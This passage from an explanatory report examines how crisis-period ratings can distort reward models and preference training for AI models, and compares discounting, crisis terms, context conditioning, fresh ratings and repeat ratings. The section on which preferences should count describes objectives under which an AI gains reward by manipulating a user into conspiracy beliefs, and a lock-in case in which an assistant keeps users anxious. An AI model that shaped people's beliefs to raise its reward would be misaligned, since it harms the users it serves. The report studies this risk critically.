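Next, the researchers would train an assistant with each reward model, using several penalty weights, and ask people to compare the assistants during the crisis and again a year or two after it. If crisis ratings entrench a temporary preference, people should favor the crisis-trained assistant during the crisis and the ordinary one afterwards. If they still favor the crisis-trained assistant, their preferences may have changed for good, and discarding the crisis ratings would be a mistake. If they never clearly preferred either assistant, the effect is probably too small to matter for those questions.

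A company with regular raters could start collecting the ordinary ratings now, at little extra cost. Without waiting for a crisis, researchers could also randomly assign some raters to read frightening news before comparing answers, much as the Italian study used a horror film. This experiment would show whether fear changes ratings of AI answers and whether training exaggerates the change, but not how long the change lasts after a real crisis.

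## Discounting, dating or re-collecting crisis-period ratings

A developer who suspects that a crisis has affected its ratings could give older ratings less weight. This works well if people's preferences have changed permanently. Just after a crisis has ended, it can make the problem worse, because the crisis ratings are then among the newest.

### Discounting by age

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted direct preference optimization (DPO) to preferences that change over time. Their method, non-stationary DPO or NS-DPO, starts from a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which an answer's score depends on the date:

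P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ at time t) = σ(r(x, y⁺, t) − r(x, y⁻, t))

The aim is to match people's preferences at the present time, T. To do this, NS-DPO multiplies each comparison's ordinary DPO loss by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is a discount factor. A comparison from the latest training period has a weight of 1. With γ at 0.95, a comparison from ten periods earlier has a weight of 0.60.

Son and colleagues also proved a guarantee for a simplified assistant whose scores depend linearly on a fixed set of features. If θₜ is the list of parameters that best fits people's preferences in period t, the proof assumes a known limit, B, on how far these parameters move in total:

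Σ ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖ ≤ B

With enough comparisons from every period, the gap between the trained assistant and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the gap takes 16 times as much data. Standard methods need only four times as much, but they assume that preferences never change.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, and 100 time periods. In one experiment, an existing reward model supplied the preferences up to a certain date and a different one supplied them afterwards. NS-DPO did best when the two reward models ranked most pairs of answers differently and the switch came late, so that few examples showed the new preferences. In such cases it was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO at predicting the new preferences. When the reward models ranked 70 percent of pairs or fewer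 differently, the methods did about equally well.

In another experiment, the opinions on world issues in the data shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO was more than 60 percent accurate, compared with about 55 percent for ordinary DPO. Adding the number of the time period to each prompt barely helped, probably because a number carries no information about what people wanted at the time and the model had not been trained on data from the test period.

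In a third experiment, the researchers assigned random dates to requests from Anthropic's harmlessness data and had reward models supply the preferences. They also set γ using the exact date of the change, which a developer would rarely know, so that ratings from just before the change had less than a hundredth of the weight of the newest ones.

In all of these experiments the new preferences lasted. None tested what happens when preferences change and then change back.

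### Discounting after a crisis

Suppose a developer has equal numbers of ratings from 100 periods, and the last 10 periods were a crisis that has just ended. The crisis supplied 10 percent of the ratings. With γ at 0.95, its share of the total weight is

(1 − 0.95¹⁰) / (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) = 0.40

If the developer always trains on the latest 100 periods, the crisis ratings' share of the total weight falls by 5 percent each period and returns to 10 percent about 27 periods after the crisis ends. Until then, discounting gives the crisis more weight than equal weighting would.

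In the sore throat example, 30 percent of raters ordinarily prefer the cautious answer, and 80 percent do in a crisis. With a penalty weight β of 0.1 and a starting model that gives each answer half the time, discounting has these effects:

| Periods since the crisis ended | Crisis share of the weight | Weighted preference for caution | Assistant's cautious answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 52% |
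| 10 | 24% | 42% | 4% |
| 27 | 10% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 3% | 32% | 0.04% |

Without discounting, the assistant would give the cautious answer 0.2 percent of the time until the crisis ratings began to leave the window. The harm on this question is mostly over after ten periods, but it lasts longer where opinion is closely divided. If 45 percent of raters ordinarily preferred caution, an assistant trained with discounting would still be cautious 80 percent of the time after ten periods, compared with 35 percent without discounting.

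If the change had been permanent, the same discounting would have been an improvement, since most raters would now want the cautious answer. Deciding whether to discount involves the same bet as choosing an estimation window for a forecast.

The theory doesn't remove this difficulty. It does cover a crisis that ends, because B limits the total movement in any direction. But a change that reverses involves twice as much movement as one that lasts, and the recommended discount factor is

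γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

where d is the number of parameters. Doubling B would lower a γ of 0.95 to 0.93. Immediately after the crisis in the example, this would raise the crisis share of the weight from 40 to 52 percent. The lower γ would forget the crisis sooner, but the assistant would be worse at first.

### What the alternatives require

The other methods differ mainly in the information they need:

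| Method | Needed for the old ratings | Needed when the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Dates, and a guess at how fast preferences change | Nothing |
| Excluding the crisis | Dates, and when the crisis began and ended | Nothing |
| Adding a crisis term | The same, plus similar questions rated in both periods | Whether there is a crisis |
| Conditioning on circumstances | The circumstances of each rating | The user's circumstances |
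| Adapting to fresh ratings | Nothing | A few recent ratings |
| Asking the same raters again | Who gave each rating | Nothing, but the crisis must be over |

Excluding the crisis ratings solves the sore throat problem if preferences have returned to normal. But it leaves the developer with no ratings on subjects that people rated only during the crisis, and with outdated preferences if the change was permanent.

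A crisis term keeps those ratings but separates their effect:

r(x, y, t) = r₀(x, y) + cₜ g(x, y)

Here cₜ is 1 during the crisis and 0 otherwise. In the example, the difference in score between the cautious and the direct answer is −0.85 in ordinary times. The crisis term adds 2.23, so the difference during the crisis is 1.39 (the figures are rounded). The developer sets c to 0 in ordinary times and could set it to 1 in a similar crisis. This works like the forecasters' month dummies, except that the developer keeps the estimated crisis effect for later use.

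If g can take any value, the ordinary scores depend only on ordinary ratings, just as if the crisis ratings had been excluded. Penalizing large values of g lets the crisis ratings also inform the ordinary scores about qualities people always want, such as clarity. But if the penalty is too strong, some of the crisis preference ends up in the ordinary scores.

Both methods need dates, which public preference datasets often lack. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the data. It proves that standard preference learning combines hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. It proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. An unusually wide range can show that something unrecorded divides the raters, but the developer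 would still have to find out whether it was a crisis.

### Conditioning on circumstances

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues argue that many ratings of AI answers, perhaps most, are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They propose giving the reward model a description of the circumstances along with the request and the answer.

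To test whether reward models can take circumstances into account, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which a change of circumstances reverses which answer is better. A model that isn't told the circumstances can only guess. Given a description of the user's situation, a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose correctly 75 percent of the time, and 96 percent after training on such examples. The examples were synthetic and made the right choice fairly obvious, so real ratings would be harder to predict.

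The models also did not always follow their instructions. When the instructions called for deliberately bad answers, GPT-4 Turbo still agreed with people's ordinary preferences on 39 percent of pairs from a public chatbot site, and the specially trained model did so on 52 percent. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need to check that adding "there is no outbreak" changes the scores.

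Pitis and colleagues also show that the error in a reward model's scores is at most the sum of two parts: error about what people want in each set of circumstances, and error about which circumstances apply. Suppose a model knows both sore throat preferences exactly but gives a 20 percent chance to an outbreak when there is none. The score difference is then

0.8 × (−0.85) + 0.2 × 1.39 = −0.40

The direct answer is still the better choice unless the model estimates the chance of an outbreak at more than 38 percent. A model can therefore avoid the worst mistakes without being certain about the circumstances.

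The circumstances of a rating are more useful than its date because they can recur, and because they differ between places on the same date. Ratings from one outbreak can guide answers in the next. But a developer can use only the circumstances it has recorded or can reconstruct. Local infection rates may be available years later, whereas usually nobody records how frightened a rater was.

### Adapting to a few fresh ratings

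A reward model could also adjust its scores using a handful of recent comparisons, without retraining. But Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that when the comparisons record only which answer won, a simplified model's predictions for some new raters stay wrong however many examples it is given.

The difficulty is that choices compress information about how strong a preference is. Score each choice as +1 or −1. If the true difference between two answers triples from 1 to 3, the average choice only rises from 0.46 to 0.91. Sun and colleagues therefore add response times, since people tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. In a standard model of decision-making,

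score difference = ½ × (average choice / average response time)

When the difference triples, the average time falls from 0.231 to 0.151 in the model's units, and the ratio of choice to time also triples, from 2 to 6.

In a simulation, using response times raised a small language model's accuracy on unfamiliar preferences from 69 to 88 percent. On real food choices made by 42 people, accuracy rose from 63 to 71 percent with 16 examples from each new group. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reliable response times may be hard to collect. Careless raters also answer quickly, and the formula would treat their speed as a sign of strong preference.

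Larger reward models can make much the same predictions regardless of which answers a user preferred. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of a user's past choices, then swapped the labels so that every rejected answer appeared as the chosen one. The swapped examples describe a user with the opposite tastes, yet about 86 percent of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the examples, because removing them sharply reduced accuracy in training, but they seem to have relied on other clues, such as the subjects a user had asked about. A developer who gave such a model new ratings after a crisis might therefore see little change in its scores.

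Wang and colleagues propose using each comparison to adjust a small set of the model's weights directly:

new weights = old weights + η v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction associated with high scores, and η is the step size. Swapping the labels reverses the adjustment. The method was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best existing methods.

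*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also adapts to a few examples and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes all the examples reflect the same standard, so a developer would have to keep crisis ratings separate from later ones.

### Asking the same raters again

Asking the original raters again keeps a change in who answers from being mistaken for a change in preferences. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer immediately, then again when a related email suggests they may have acted on it.

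Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One participant had passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. The drop in trust was barely statistically significant, and none of the other four qualities tested changed significantly. With so few people, the study is better evidence that repeat ratings are practical than that trust usually falls.

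After a crisis, a developer could start by repeating a small sample of the ratings. If 80 percent of raters chose the cautious answer during the crisis and 30 percent do a year later, 100 repeated ratings would be enough to detect the change, with a margin of error of about 9 points. A small shift on a closely divided question would take far more ratings to detect. The developer also needs a way to contact the original raters, and can't use this method while the crisis continues.

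### Whether models follow changed preferences

Even an assistant that remembers everything a user has told it may not recognize that the user now wants something else. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. In one case, a user who liked philosophical questioning becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but mentions only the new job. The assistant must later choose the answer that suits the user best from options that include one based on the old preference.

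When the 25 models in the main test answered incorrectly, they chose the outdated option 29 percent of the time on average, compared with the 25 percent expected if mistakes were spread evenly. Every model chose it more often than expected. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 53 percent of all questions correctly. But accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so outdated preferences explain a small part of the difficulty. The researchers had also kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the conversations.

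Li and colleagues gave two newer models 200 questions and only the relevant conversations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 27 percent correctly and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 58 percent. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these figures to 49 and 69 percent. Search and memory tools did not help, because a conversation about a new job may share no words with a question about advice.

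This gives developers a reason to state a change explicitly rather than expect an assistant to infer it from news that a crisis is over. However, the benchmark is about individual users and does not test reward models trained on crisis ratings.

To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated those preferences again two weeks later. After 17.5 percent of the experiences, between two and five of the six ratings changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that change may be noise. The surveys tracked 52 everyday preferences throughout, so other researchers could use the data to see which changes reversed within three months.

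### Which preferences should count

Each of these methods favors a particular set of preferences, such as the latest ones for discounting and those of ordinary times for exclusion. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines how to choose which preferences an AI should serve when people's preferences change and the AI itself can change them.

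They describe a person's state of mind as θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and write R_θ for how a person in that state would value an AI's action. They then compare eight objectives, which differ in whose valuation counts. One adds up the person's valuations at each moment:

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where s is the situation and a is the AI's action. This can reward manipulation. In their example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, the AI gets a higher total by converting him.

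Another objective always uses the person's initial state, θ₀. This can produce what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the developer collects his ratings, the AI will keep him believing them. Retraining may not help, because Bob will ask for conspiracy theories again.

Training once on crisis ratings resembles this second objective. An assistant that kept sending people to the doctor might keep them worried about minor symptoms, so their new ratings would still favor caution. No one seems to have observed this, but it would let a crisis preference persist even if developers regularly collected new ratings.

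A third objective uses the preferences people would have had at each moment without the AI. This seems to suit a passing crisis, since it would follow crisis preferences while they lasted and ordinary ones afterwards. But a developer can't observe what people would have wanted without the AI. The objective also doesn't reward helping people improve their preferences, and it can still reward unwanted influence.

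The most cautious objective allows an AI to act only if the person would judge the result at least as good as inaction in every state of mind they might reach. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI chooses one that no other policy beats in one state of mind without being judged worse in another. Often the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. The paper also shows that changing the story behind an example can reverse people's intuitions about it without changing the mathematics. In the sore throat example, too, the figures would be the same whether the crisis raters were panicking or had learned something important.

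### A test case: hospital beds

The earlier example of hospitals short of intensive-care beds makes it easier to assess the case for each kind of judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients need a bed and there are 60. Half the patients have an 80 percent chance of surviving with a bed, half have a 40 percent chance, and nobody survives without one. Ranking patients by their chance of survival saves 50 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.4 = 44 people. If arrival order is unrelated to survival chances, taking patients in that order saves 60 × 0.6 = 36, since their average chance is 60 percent. With 100 beds, both policies save 60.

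People asked on an ordinary day might prefer order of arrival because it seems fair and causes no deaths when everyone soon gets a bed. Applying that judgment in the shortage would lead to eight more deaths. The best argument for ordinary-time judgments therefore relies on asking calm people about a clearly described shortage. They can think without fear, and most of them don't know whether they would be among the patients who benefit.

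People who have worked through a shortage may know things that calm raters overlook, such as how reliably staff can estimate survival in the first hour. A hospital needs a triage policy most when beds are short, and if it discards every judgment made in a shortage, it loses the evidence closest to those conditions. But these judgments may mix experience with fear, and the hospital may keep applying them after the shortage ends. Once there were enough beds, ranking patients by their chance of survival would make the sickest wait longest without saving anyone.

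A conditional rule could rank patients by their chance of survival when there are too few beds, and by order of arrival otherwise. The survival ranking would end with the shortage, without anyone having to notice that opinions had changed. In this example, the conditional rule is better than applying either policy all the time. It still requires accurate bed counts and current survival estimates, and it may not fit a crisis its designers didn't foresee, such as a shortage of nurses.

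The most cautious of the eight objectives does badly here. If staff would otherwise take patients in order of arrival, and people in even one possible state of mind preferred that order during a shortage, the AI could not rank patients by chance of survival, and the eight additional deaths would count as the result of doing nothing.

A conditional rule also doesn't settle disagreements about what to do in a shortage. Calm and frightened raters might read the same description of 100 patients and 60 beds and choose different policies. Keswani and colleagues hold that when a person's judgment changes, which version an AI should follow depends on why it changed. A hospital could ask staff who had worked through a shortage to judge it again a year later and explain any change. Their later answers would be the better guide if they had since learned how the patients fared, but the earlier ones might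 be if they had only forgotten what the shortage was like.
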